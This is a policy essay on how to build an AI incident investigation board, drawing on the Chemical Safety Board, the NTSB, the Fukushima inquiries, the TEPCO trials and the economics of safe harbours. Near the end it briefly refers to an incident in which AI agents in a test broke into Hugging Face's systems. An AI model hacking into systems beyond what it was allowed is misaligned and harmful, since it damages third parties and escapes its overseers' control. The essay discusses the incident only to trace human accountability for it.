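The sixth proposal was already before Congress when the CSB began one of its most important recent cases. On 26 May 2026 a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid burst at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* that the board's money might run out before it finished the investigation. The White House budget office told her that the CSB was "an unconstitutional independent agency" and duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA.

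| Step in the fiscal 2027 budget | Amount for the CSB |
|---|---|
| President's proposal | $0 |
| House draft, before the accident | $8 million |
| House committee's amendment, 3 June | $14 million |
| Stopgap law, signed 2 September | About the 2026 rate, until 11 December |
| Full-year budget | Apparently not yet law in early December |

The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary* gives the draft figure. Eight days after the tank burst, the committee adopted an amendment from Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez that restored the rest, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). The timing suggests that the accident helped, although Congress had also rejected closing the agency in earlier years.

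The stopgap announced in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) holds most programmes at their 2026 level (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the full-year bill on 12 November.

By August the investigators had found that a contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed, according to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reported that the investigators were still working out the cause. If the CSB had closed at the end of September, it could not have explained why the mill was still using the tank.

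The claim that other agencies already do this work is weak. After the Deer Park fire, the EPA measured pollution to guide the cleanup and assess fines. OSHA found that no workers had been hurt and saw no reason to go further. Only the CSB tried to find out what had gone wrong, according to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations*. Congress could give the EPA that job, but the EPA would then have to judge its own rules.

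In theory the CSB can make its own case for money, because its statute bars officials from requiring it to get approval for its budget request before sending it to Congress. But the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* requests no money. It describes the agency's work in a paragraph and then reports that the president proposes $0. Board members may lose their jobs for exercising their legal right to speak, which limits its usefulness.

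Congress can make funding steadier. The House bill funds the CSB for a single year, but it funds much of the Indian Health Service a year in advance and sets aside a reserve for fighting wildfires, whose cost nobody can predict. An AI board could have both advance funding, so that a budget dispute would not interrupt a case, and a reserve, so that a large accident would not use up the money for all its other cases. But Congress would then find it harder to discipline a board that was wasting its money.

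### Why the chemical industry defended its investigator

When the White House tried to close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 2025, chemical companies, unions and trade groups widely supported the board, according to TribLive. Support from the industry it investigates is slightly suspicious. The CSB has no power to punish, so companies might be defending it because it is harmless.

Companies also have respectable reasons to support the board. Its reports let them learn from a competitor's explosion, and they have an interest in preventing accidents elsewhere because an explosion at one plant can bring stricter rules for every plant. According to TribLive, companies tend to adopt the board's guidance even though they don't have to. Leniency toward companies would not easily explain why unions also support the board, because the accidents kill union members.

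A company under investigation may view the investigator differently from the industry as a whole. Transocean resisted subpoenas from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) for years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The CSB has also recommended expensive measures, including a federal combustible dust standard that it first requested in 2006 and OSHA has never issued. If the board were merely protecting the industry, it would probably not keep asking for new regulation.

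Companies' support therefore suggests that they value the lessons and do not fear the penalties. That support would probably shrink if the CSB could order changes. Endorsements from AI developers would likewise be weak evidence of a new investigation board's quality. A developer's response to the board's request for its internal messages would be more informative.

### Dismissing the members

Congress has tried to protect the members of many agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers call this removal protection. The CSB and NTSB statutes both contain it, but the Supreme Court has now cast doubt on it.

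The protection rested mainly on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy, and in 1935 the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the statutory grounds for removal. Both sued, and Bedoya later resigned. A district court ordered Slaughter's return, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case (Mayer Brown, 2026).

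On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that Congress may not give removal protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of turning the president's duty to carry out the laws into permission to defy them.

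The Court ruled more narrowly in a separate case about the Federal Reserve, letting Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her post while her lawsuit continues. The administration had said it was dismissing her for cause but had not let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Members of an investigation board could argue that *Slaughter* does not cover them, because finding the cause of an accident is not executive power. This argument is reasonable but risky, because existing boards do more than find causes. The CSB issues subpoenas and in 2020 issued a binding rule on reporting accidents, and the NTSB decides appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. The White House had called the CSB's independence unconstitutional even before the ruling. A new AI board would be in a stronger position if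 Congress left reporting rules and penalties to another agency, but its designers should assume that the president will be able to dismiss its members.

In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the vice-chairman of the NTSB, and Brown sued. The five-member board still had enough members to continue its work, including its inquiry into the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington that January. But it is hard to measure how much more careful such a dismissal makes the remaining members.

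Congress could still make dismissals awkward by requiring the president to give it written reasons 30 days in advance, as it did for inspectors general. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without that notice, and a judge who found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them. Congress would protect independence more effectively by giving the career staff duties that do not depend on who sits on the board, such as opening compulsory cases and securing evidence.

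### Investigators who answer to a legislature

Japan's Diet kept the government out of its Fukushima inquiry, NAIIC, by making the appointments itself. A joint committee of the two houses recommended the ten members, both houses approved them, and the presiding officers appointed them. The governing party did not control the upper house at the time, so it could not fill the commission with allies. NAIIC answered to no ministry, and the prime minister could not dismiss a commissioner for asking embarrassing questions.

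NAIIC's members were independent of the government and the industry, but they still had opinions. Ishibashi Katsuhiko, a seismologist, had warned for years that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. Tanaka Mitsuhiko, who had once helped design a reactor vessel for Fukushima Daiichi, had argued before his appointment that the earthquake might have broken pipes in reactor 1. NAIIC was the only one of the four main inquiries to take that possibility seriously. The two men may have noticed something the other inquiries missed, or their existing views may have biased them. A commission can reasonably include such people if others test their theories and it publishes any disagreement in its report.

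The United States has used a similar design. In 2002 Congress placed the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the legislative branch and gave it subpoena power. Each party ended up with five of the ten seats. The Supreme Court accepted in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people chosen by Congress may gather information, though they may not enforce the law. Since a safety investigator needs to enforce only its own subpoenas, this design might avoid the problem of *Slaughter*.

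A commission with equal numbers of members from two parties would shift the political pressure rather than remove it. The members can deadlock, and legislators who receive donations from AI companies might choose them. The 9/11 Commission, which was split this way, also began with only $3 million and had to ask for more. This design is better suited to a rare disaster that raises questions about the government itself than to routine cases.

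### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A body that exists only by executive order has much less protection. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board this way in 2021 to study major computer attacks, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. The board had no subpoena power, and its members were senior officials and experts from companies such as Google, who kept their ordinary jobs.

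The board could still criticize a company harshly. Its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service found that Microsoft, which had cooperated with the review, could have prevented the attack and had an inadequate security culture. Dmitri Alperovitch served as acting deputy chair for this review in place of Heather Adkins of Google, a Microsoft competitor.

The board's choice of cases was less impressive. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal departments, including Homeland Security. It instead studied a flaw in widely used software, and never produced a report on SolarWinds. Homeland Security said that others had already examined the attack closely. That may have been a good reason, but an inquiry might also have embarrassed the department.

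In January 2025 the new administration issued a memo ending the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and never finished. The CSB, which Congress created by statute, has survived five attempts to close it, although it has far less political support than the telephone companies' customers do. A bill introduced in November 2026 would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents by statute.

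### Control over the report

The CSB needs no other agency's approval to publish, but its members can stop a report by voting against it or by failing to vote. This matters more when the board has only two members. A statute could require the board to publish the staff's draft, along with any member's objections, if it has not voted within, say, 90 days. Occasionally a bad draft would become public, which would do real harm if it wrongly blamed a product or a person. The board could reduce that risk by letting the people concerned comment first.

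The NTSB usually opens a public file of factual reports, test results and interviews before its members vote on the cause of an accident. Engineers outside the agency can then check whether the evidence supports the members' conclusion. An AI board could likewise publish redacted transcripts and test results before it votes. Developers could ask it to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but the board would decide what to remove.

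### How companies take part in NTSB investigations

The NTSB has about 400 employees and cannot employ an expert on every engine and aircraft, so it relies on specialists from the organisations involved, which it calls parties to the investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part in every aviation case, and the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union often do too.

The parties' specialists join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders, and an NTSB investigator leads each group. The specialists help gather and check facts, and must not release information without permission. They do not take part when the NTSB's staff analyse the evidence or when its members decide the cause, but each party may submit its own proposed conclusions.

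Including manufacturers and unions as parties to an investigation gives the NTSB knowledge it could not afford to buy, and it gets safety information to the manufacturer quickly. If a part is cracking, the company's engineer in the working group can warn colleagues that day. Having several parties also helps because the pilots' union will object if the manufacturer tries to blame the pilots.

But the companies choose which specialists to send and know which documents exist. Boeing was a party to the investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996. The NTSB learned only in 1999 of Boeing's 1980 study of heat around the fuel tanks of a military version of the same aircraft. Boeing said the omission was inadvertent. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that the NTSB had asked to review its methods, warned the same year that lawsuits gave the parties a strong motive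 to influence an investigation. It recommended using more experts from universities and government laboratories. Passengers' families cannot be parties, so nobody in the working groups represents them.

The NTSB's main sanction is to exclude a party from an investigation, but this threat is credible only when investigators can manage without the company's help. In 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California, and the driver died. Tesla publicly discussed the cause during the investigation. The NTSB said it had removed Tesla as a party, while Tesla said it had withdrawn. The investigators still obtained the data they needed and found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier while the driver was distracted.

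An AI board would have to use something like this system, because nobody outside a developer knows its software well enough to explain an odd entry in a log. The board could also invite the victim, the cloud provider and any outside testers. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's engineers would have had the skill and motive to challenge OpenAI's account. A developer's engineers should explain the systems and correct factual mistakes, but they should not choose the evidence or help write the conclusions. The board should also record every change a party requests.

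### Conflicts of interest among AI experts

RAND's remedy is harder to apply to AI because university laboratories often depend on developers for money, computing power or access to models. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one or may want to. Many own shares in one, and those shares may be worth far more than a government salary.

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or a company with which they are negotiating a job. One exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of the companies involved. An AI board should set that limit at zero for AI developers and their main suppliers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already forbids many of its employees from owning shares in companies on a published list.

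Officials who sell shares to comply with ethics rules can often postpone the tax on their profit, which removes one obstacle to recruitment. Shares in a private company are harder to sell, because the owner may need the company's permission. Anyone who cannot sell should not work on any AI case, because an incident at a rival company could also affect the value of their shares. The law should also free investigators, in their work for the board, from any promise not to criticise a former employer. OpenAI used to require such promises from departing staff, but released former staff from them in 2024 after public criticism.

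Investigators should recuse themselves from cases that involve a recent employer, but too broad a rule could leave nobody to do the work. Suppose a board has 20 specialists, four from each of five developers. If they avoid only their former employers' cases, 16 can work on any investigation. If they must also avoid the cases of their former employers' rivals, none can. A sensible compromise would bar people from a former employer's cases for at least two years. They could work on a rival's case, but somebody without ties to the industry should lead it.

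The drawback of requiring independence is that the people who know the failed system best cannot investigate it. They can still be witnesses, so the board can use their knowledge without letting them write the findings.

The general federal rules restrict how former officials may lobby the government, but usually let them work for a company they once investigated. A cooling-off period would forbid such work for a year or two. This would make a future job less valuable as a reward for leniency, as in the earlier worked example. It would also discourage good applicants, because two years is a long time in a field that changes this quickly.

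The government could pay people during the ban. If six specialists left each year and each received $200,000 for a year's wait, the cost would be $1.2 million, or almost 9% of a budget the size of the CSB's. That is a lot for a small agency but small compared with the cost of a corrupted investigation into a major accident. The ban should also cover consulting fees and shares, or companies would use those to pay people instead.

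The House bill caps what the CSB may pay an outside expert at the daily equivalent of the top federal rate for senior specialists, a little over $200,000 a year. Leading AI researchers can earn many times that. Congress could let an AI board pay more, as it has done for some financial regulators. The board's pay would still not match the developers', so it would attract mainly people who wanted the work for its own sake, were early in their careers or had already made their money. The last group may be good investigators, but they are also likely to have friends at the companies they left.

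The board would depend less on AI companies if it trained its own staff. Engineers from aviation, computer security or nuclear power already know how to reconstruct an accident, and could learn how language models work. This would take a few years, during which the board would have to rely on the companies more than it should.

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators $400,000 worth of AI use. A board that bought the same amount for each of six cases a year would spend $2.4 million, about 17% of the US Chemical Safety Board's budget, and longer investigations would need more. The board should still pay for its own AI use, and it should check results using models from at least two sources. A model from the company under investigation may share the failing that caused the accident, while sending evidence to a rival's model could expose the company's trade secrets. Models that the board can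 download and run on its own machines avoid both dangers, but they are often less capable.

Those machines would have to be secure, and the CSB's information security has been weak. Its inspector general rated it at level 2, below the level 4 that the White House budget office considers effective. Level 2 means that the CSB had formal policies but did not apply them consistently. The CSB has also had no chief information officer since June 2025. A developer ordered to give such a board its transcripts and access records could reasonably object, but developers could also use that objection to withhold damaging evidence.

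## Rules on blame, liability and confidential testimony

Engineers and companies hand over damaging evidence more readily if they know who else may use it. Legislators can offer them four kinds of protection, which people often run together under the phrase "no-blame investigation":

- Under a no-blame rule, investigators do not decide who was at fault or who should pay.
- Under an anonymity rule, they leave people's names out of the report.
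- Under an inadmissibility rule, nobody may use their findings in a later lawsuit.
- Under a witness protection rule, nobody may punish people for what they tell investigators.

A board can have one of these rules without the others. It could decline to judge anyone and still publish the name of the engineer who ignored an alarm. A lawyer could also read its report to a jury, even if the report named no one.

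| Protection | CSB | NTSB | Annex 13 (international aviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | No rule in its statute | Yes, by regulation | Yes |
| Anonymity | No rule in its statute | Custom, not law | Countries should avoid disclosing names |
| Inadmissibility | Conclusions, findings and recommendations, in suits for damages | Board reports, in suits for damages, with limits on cockpit recordings | Countries keep the investigation separate from court cases and withhold some records |
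| Witness protection | No rule in its statute | No immunity | No immunity, but witness statements are usually confidential |

### What American law protects

Congress gave the CSB only an inadmissibility rule. Under the CSB's statute, nobody may use the board's "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" about an accident in a suit for damages. Claimants can still use many of the documents and measurements behind those conclusions, because the public has a right to see the board's records, apart from trade secrets. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony by Employees in Legal Proceedings*, CSB staff may testify if the board's general counsel agrees, but they may not use the investigation report in their testimony.

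The NTSB's rule looks broader because the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* allows "no part of a report" to be used in civil suits for damages. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) applies this only to the report that contains the board's own determinations, such as the probable cause. Claimants can generally use the investigators' separate factual reports.

Lawyers still disagree about which parts of an NTSB report count as factual. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. One side had argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible.

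Under a separate rule, a party to a lawsuit can obtain an unpublished cockpit recording only if the party could not get a fair trial without it. The court must keep the recording from anyone who does not need it for the case.

The NTSB's no-blame rule comes from its own regulations, so the board could change it without asking Congress. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the board does not investigate to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". Its reports usually refer to "the captain" or "the controller" instead of giving names, but this is only a custom. Witnesses get no immunity. They may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer but may not argue for the witness's employer. An AI board should copy this limit on representatives, because an engineer may be reluctant to criticise a decision while the company's lawyer is defending it.

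### How aviation added its protections

Paragraph 3.1 of Annex 13, issued by the United Nations' aviation agency (ICAO), makes prevention the "sole objective" of an air accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability (SKYbrary, *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). The annex's definitions state that identifying a cause "does not imply the assignment of fault" (ICAO, *Annex 13 Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, 2010).

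The first edition dates from 1951, but most of the protections came much later. Amendments adopted in 1975 set out the objective of an investigation and gave some records a privileged status. In 1994 ICAO added a rule that proceedings to apportion blame should be separate from the investigation, and its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) repeats this rule. Provisions for voluntary reporting without punishment followed in 2001. ICAO did not add a provision against disclosing the names of people involved until 2010, when it also removed the pilot's name from the notice that countries send each other after an accident.

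The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13 Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024) has applied since November 2024 and has an appendix on protecting records. Under Annex 13, countries should not release witness statements, cockpit recordings or investigators' opinions for purposes other than investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. Judges in different countries may weigh the benefit and harm differently, so a pilot cannot be certain that a statement will stay confidential.

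### What prosecutors may still do

Both American inadmissibility rules apply only to suits for damages. Prosecutors can bring charges over the same accident and use the evidence safety investigators collected, although the ordinary rules of evidence may exclude a board's opinions. In 1996 oxygen generators caught fire in the hold of a ValuJet airliner, which crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. The maintenance contractor SabreTech had handled the generators, and in 1999 prosecutors charged the company and three of its employees. A jury acquitted the two employees who stood trial.

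The boards may also share evidence. The NTSB's regulations commit it to exchanging information with other federal agencies promptly. The CSB may give even confidential business records to federal officials who enforce the Clean Air Act. An engineer who speaks candidly to either board therefore has no guarantee that the interview will be kept from regulators or prosecutors.

### Criticism without a verdict

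In his preface to the National Diet of Japan's summary, NAIIC's chairman, Kurokawa, wrote that the goal of the commission's report was not to lay blame. But he acknowledged that the report "singles out numerous individuals and organizations for harsh criticism" and referred to "willful negligence". The commission concluded that the government, the regulators and TEPCO had "effectively betrayed" the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents.

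NAIIC's position makes sense if "blame" means deciding who is legally liable, which NAIIC left to the courts. But "willful negligence" is close to a legal verdict, and such language gives witnesses in the next inquiry a reason to bring lawyers. NAIIC could have conveyed the same facts by stating what the managers knew, when they knew it and what they postponed.

The opposite mistake, leaving out decisions that contributed to an accident, is more dangerous when an industry has captured its investigators. They can use a no-blame rule as an excuse to omit a senior manager's decision, on the ground that mentioning it would sound like an accusation. A statute should therefore require investigators to describe every decision that contributed to an accident, including those by executives and regulators, but forbid them to rule on liability.

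### The Yoshida testimony

The Cabinet's committee heard its witnesses in private and promised them that it would not try to hold anyone responsible. Yoshida Masao, the manager of Fukushima Daiichi, spoke to it for about 28 hours in 2011.

Yoshida became famous for defying the order to stop pumping seawater, but in 2008 he had headed the TEPCO department that dealt with the tsunami risk. He was frank about that too. *TEPCO and its governance* quotes him calling himself "almost an amateur" in the subject and dismissing the academics' warnings as no basis for designing a plant. (Okuyama, an Asahi Shimbun journalist, wrote this chapter of the Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a follow-up to the private inquiry.) Yoshida would probably have been more guarded with a prosecutor.

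In 2012 Yoshida asked the government in writing not to publish the interviews, partly because he might have misremembered some events. He died in July 2013. In May 2014 the Asahi Shimbun, which had obtained the transcripts, reported that most of the plant's workers had fled against his orders. Other newspapers obtained the transcripts and disputed its account. The government published the transcripts on 11 September 2014, explaining that selective quotation was already causing the misunderstandings Yoshida had feared. The Asahi withdrew its article the same day.

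Publication corrected a false and damaging story about the workers, so there was a good case for it. But it also showed future witnesses that a government can set aside their wishes about confidentiality when the politics change. A statute would have been firmer than the committee's promise, and could, for example, have let a judge release the passages needed to correct a leak.

### What the TEPCO trials revealed

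The inquiries found that TEPCO's engineers had simulated a very large tsunami and that managers had not acted on the results. Testimony and records from the later court cases show that the engineers pressed hard for defences and that managers overruled them for weak reasons.

In 2002 the government's earthquake research body warned that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Around the end of 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers decided they had to use this forecast to comply with the regulator's new guidelines. In spring 2008 a subsidiary calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which was 10 metres above sea level. The engineers began studying plans for a breakwater and a sea wall.

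On 31 July 2008 Muto Sakae, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast. TEPCO would keep its old, lower estimate until the society reported. Takao Makoto, an engineering manager, testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Sakai Toshiaki, saw the decision as a way to gain time. Another engineer, Kaneto Toshimichi, did not expect the study to overturn the forecast and assumed that TEPCO would have to build defences eventually.

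The engineers tried again in 2009, proposing a team from several departments. The manager of another group asked Sakai how he could expect busy manufacturers to work on the problem when nobody had settled the height of the wave. Muto had left the height unsettled by sending the question out for study, and that delay was now a reason to delay the work again.

Yamashita Kazuhiko, the second in command of Yoshida's department, admitted to prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. Court records also show that the engineers had little influence because reactor specialists held most of the important posts and civil engineers rarely got to speak to them. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet senior people in the smoking room. A company can fix this kind of organizational problem without anyone going to prison.

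The records also show that on 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, TEPCO staff asked officials to soften the wording of a new government forecast about past tsunamis. A revised draft on 8 March contained a qualification of the kind they wanted.

Prosecutors had uncovered the details of the 2008 and 2009 decisions by 2013, but they declined to bring charges and kept their files closed. The public learned the details between 2017 and 2019, after a citizens' panel forced a trial. According to Okuyama, none of the accident reports describes these details, so none contains lessons from them.

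This counts seriously against the inquiries, but it is weak evidence against the no-blame rule. NAIIC had about six months. The prosecutors had longer, and the engineers testified in court seven or more years after the accident, when TEPCO had new managers. The secrecy of the criminal files did at least as much damage, because an inquiry that had seen them could have reported the same facts years earlier.

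### The verdicts

Muto, the former chairman Katsumata Tsunehisa and the former vice-president Takekuro Ichiro were charged with professional negligence causing death and injury. The dead included 44 people, mostly hospital patients, who died after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three defendants in September 2019. It doubted that the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, and the Supreme Court upheld those of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025. Katsumata had died in 2024, which ended his case.

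TEPCO's shareholders had meanwhile sued former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 a different panel of the Tokyo District Court found the forecast reliable enough that the executives should have acted, and noted that waterproofing important rooms might have prevented the disaster. It ordered the same three men and the former president Shimizu Masataka to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen (roughly $95 billion). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision because it thought the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

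Judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence because they had to decide whether a known but disputed risk created a legal duty to act. Engineers need less certainty than courts do, so a credible forecast could have justified waterproof doors even if the law did not require them.

Fear of these lawsuits also affected TEPCO's account of the accident. In 2012 a manager, Anegawa Takafumi, began a franker version of the company's report. The public relations and planning departments fiercely opposed it, because admitting that the disaster was partly man-made would amount to "selling out" former executives who might face lawsuits. TEPCO published the new version in 2013, but still defended its precautions as appropriate and reasonable in court filings in 2017 and 2019. An inadmissibility rule that covers only the investigators' report would not remove this pressure, so a law might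 also cover the candid accounts that companies prepare for investigators.

### When a company would rather stay silent

The same pressure applies to a company that discovers an incident nobody else knows about. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing it would cost 50 in fines, compensation and lost business. Hiding it would cost 150 if someone found out, and the chance of that is 20%. Hiding it therefore costs 30 on average, so a company that cares only about money stays silent.

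| Invented case | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20% × 150 = 30 | Hide |
| Safe harbour for prompt disclosure | 20 | 20% × 150 = 30 | Disclose |
| Better detection | 50 | 40% × 150 = 60 | Disclose |
| Heavier penalty for hiding | 50 | 20% × 300 = 60 | Disclose |

A safe harbour is a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report an incident promptly and candidly. It is easier to introduce than better detection, but it weakens the company's incentive to prevent incidents. In the baseline case, the company expects each incident to cost it 30. The safe harbour lowers that to 20, whereas better detection raises it to 50 and strengthens the incentive. A legislator who knew these figures would set the discounted cost just below 30, but in practice nobody knows them that precisely.

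*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, proposes both safe harbours and a deposit that developers would get back gradually if they reported in good faith. In the example, losing a deposit of 110 on discovery would raise the average cost of hiding to 52, just enough to make disclosure cheaper. The government would already hold the money, so it would not have to spend years in court collecting it.

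American pilots have had a safe harbour since the 1970s. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally imposes no penalty, although it can still record the violation. The reports go to NASA, which does not regulate pilots and removes their names. The scheme excludes crimes, accidents and pilots with a proven violation in the previous five years. It has succeeded with pilots, but AI developers may respond differently because they may risk their reputation with every customer rather than a licence.

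In September 2026 GovAI recommended trying out safe harbours for AI. A trial makes sense because the example depends on the chance of discovery, which nobody has measured. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reporting, and that broad duties to report could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. But outsiders may have almost no chance of discovering a near miss inside a developer's own systems. If that chance is 2%, hiding the incident costs 3 on average, which is less than reporting it costs even under the safe harbour in the table. Some companies would still report out of conscience or a wish for public trust, or because a whistleblower might speak first.

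### Concealment and recklessness

A company that investigators catch hiding an incident should lose all protection, because a safe harbour works only if hiding an incident is worse for the company than disclosing it. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison. An AI law could apply the same penalty to deleting or altering transcripts after an incident.

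The discount for reporting an incident should shrink with delay but not disappear until someone else discovers the incident. Suppose a company has hidden an incident for a month, and confessing now would cost the full 150. It will keep hiding, at an average cost of 30. If the law reduced the cost of a late confession to 28, the company would come forward, but it would still have done better to report at once for 20.

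Denying protection to reckless companies as well could discourage reports of the most serious incidents, which are the most likely to involve recklessness and the ones investigators most need to hear about. The argument for denying it is that a developer could otherwise ignore warnings, cause a disaster and escape the consequences by filing a report. But a company may be unable to predict how its conduct will be judged. In TEPCO's case, prosecutors, a citizens' panel and several courts had the whole file and still disagreed for more than a decade about whether its executives had been negligent. A company's lawyer with a few hours to decide could not know the answer, and would probably advise silence.

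A better rule would protect a company's incident report but not the conduct it describes. Prompt reporting would reduce the regulator's fines. Prosecutors could not use the report against the company, but they could still prove recklessness from other evidence, such as emails or testimony. A court would decide whether the company had been reckless, because an investigation board that ruled on this would be determining blame. As with pilots, companies that kept repeating the same failure would lose the reduction in fines, because they could otherwise treat it as permission to continue.

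### What victims lose

In 1989 an engine broke apart on a United Airlines flight, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people. *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (N.D. Ill. 1991) records that victims who sued wanted to show the jury the NTSB's report, and that United and General Electric, which had made the engine, asked the court to exclude it. A rule that makes such reports inadmissible requires claimants to prove, with their own experts, what government investigators may already have established with public money.

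One reason to accept this drawback is that a jury might treat an investigator's conclusion as settled when it is only probable and nobody has cross-examined the investigator about it. Another is that companies taking part in an investigation would fight over every sentence if the report could cost them a billion dollars. The rule is neutral in form, since a company cannot show a jury a report that clears it either. Everyone can read a published report, so it may affect settlements even if no jury sees it.

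Keeping the board's conclusions out of court would hurt claimants more in AI cases than in crash cases. A crash victim's expert can examine a broken engine part, but only the developer and the official investigators may have access to the model that failed. Even if the developer let claimants rerun the model, they could not afford the hundreds of runs needed. A statute should therefore exclude the board's conclusions but release its evidence to claimants, including relevant transcripts, test settings and the results of any reruns. It should state that rerun results count as evidence, or lawyers will argue that they are conclusions and must be excluded.

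Individual victims would probably lose most. Hugging Face had its own logs and engineers, but someone denied a loan by a faulty system would have neither. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users may get a blog post.

A safe harbour can also hurt victims if it cancels their compensation. Suppose the 50 in the example consists of 30 in fines and 20 in compensation. Waiving the fines reduces the company's cost to 20, and the victims still receive all their compensation. If the company had stayed silent, they would have received it only one time in five, or 4 on average. If the law cancelled the compensation instead of the fines, they would learn what had happened to them but receive nothing. Safe harbours should reduce fines, not damages. If the damages are so large that companies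 still hide incidents, the government could require developers to carry insurance that covers the damages.

### Running criminal and safety inquiries together

Safety investigators and prosecutors can share most physical and digital evidence, but sharing interviews is harder. If an investigation board can pass an engineer's statement to prosecutors, a good lawyer will advise the engineer to say little. Canadian law does more than American law to prevent this. Nobody may use a statement to Canada's transport safety board against the person who made it, except in a prosecution for perjury or a few similar offences.

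An AI law could copy this rule, covering individual staff but not the company, whose records prosecutors could still obtain themselves. The law should also forbid employers to dismiss or demote people for what they tell investigators. Prosecutors would lose some confessions, but they could still question the same staff, who could refuse to answer.

Prosecutors should share evidence with the investigation board more freely than the board shares it with them. The Tokyo prosecutors knew by 2013 why TEPCO had postponed its tsunami defences, but for about four years nobody could use this knowledge to make other plants safer. A statute could require prosecutors to give the board any evidence of a continuing danger at once, and the rest within a year unless a judge agreed that this would endanger a trial. In the United States, Congress would also have to make an exception to the secrecy of grand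 juries, the panels that hear evidence before many federal charges. The board could then warn other developers while withholding details that might prejudice a jury.

### When the model gets the blame

"The agents broke into Hugging Face" is accurate, but it also suits a company's managers because it puts the blame on models, which nobody can fine, dismiss or embarrass. Air accident investigators were once similarly tempted to stop at "pilot error", which spared the people who had designed the cockpit or the schedule. Blaming an AI agent is even easier because, unlike a pilot, it has no union to object on its behalf.

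Criminal law may not cover some AI incidents, because many offences depend on what a person intended. The main American law against computer hacking, for example, generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system and nobody at the company intended it to, prosecutors may have no one to charge. A claimant can still sue the company for negligence, but a safety investigation may be the only inquiry that examines the managers' decisions closely and publishes its findings.

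Naming the company is not enough either. Richards and colleagues found few or no formal responses to many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. Their data come from press coverage and may not represent AI incidents in general, but they give no reason to think that public attention will make managers explain themselves.

Investigators should trace each harmful act by a model to the human decisions that made it possible. For the July attack, they would ask who chose a test with impossible tasks, who decided how closely to monitor it and who approved the restart on 7 July. They can still protect junior staff by writing "an engineer on call" instead of a name. Senior people should get less anonymity, because their authority helps explain what happened.

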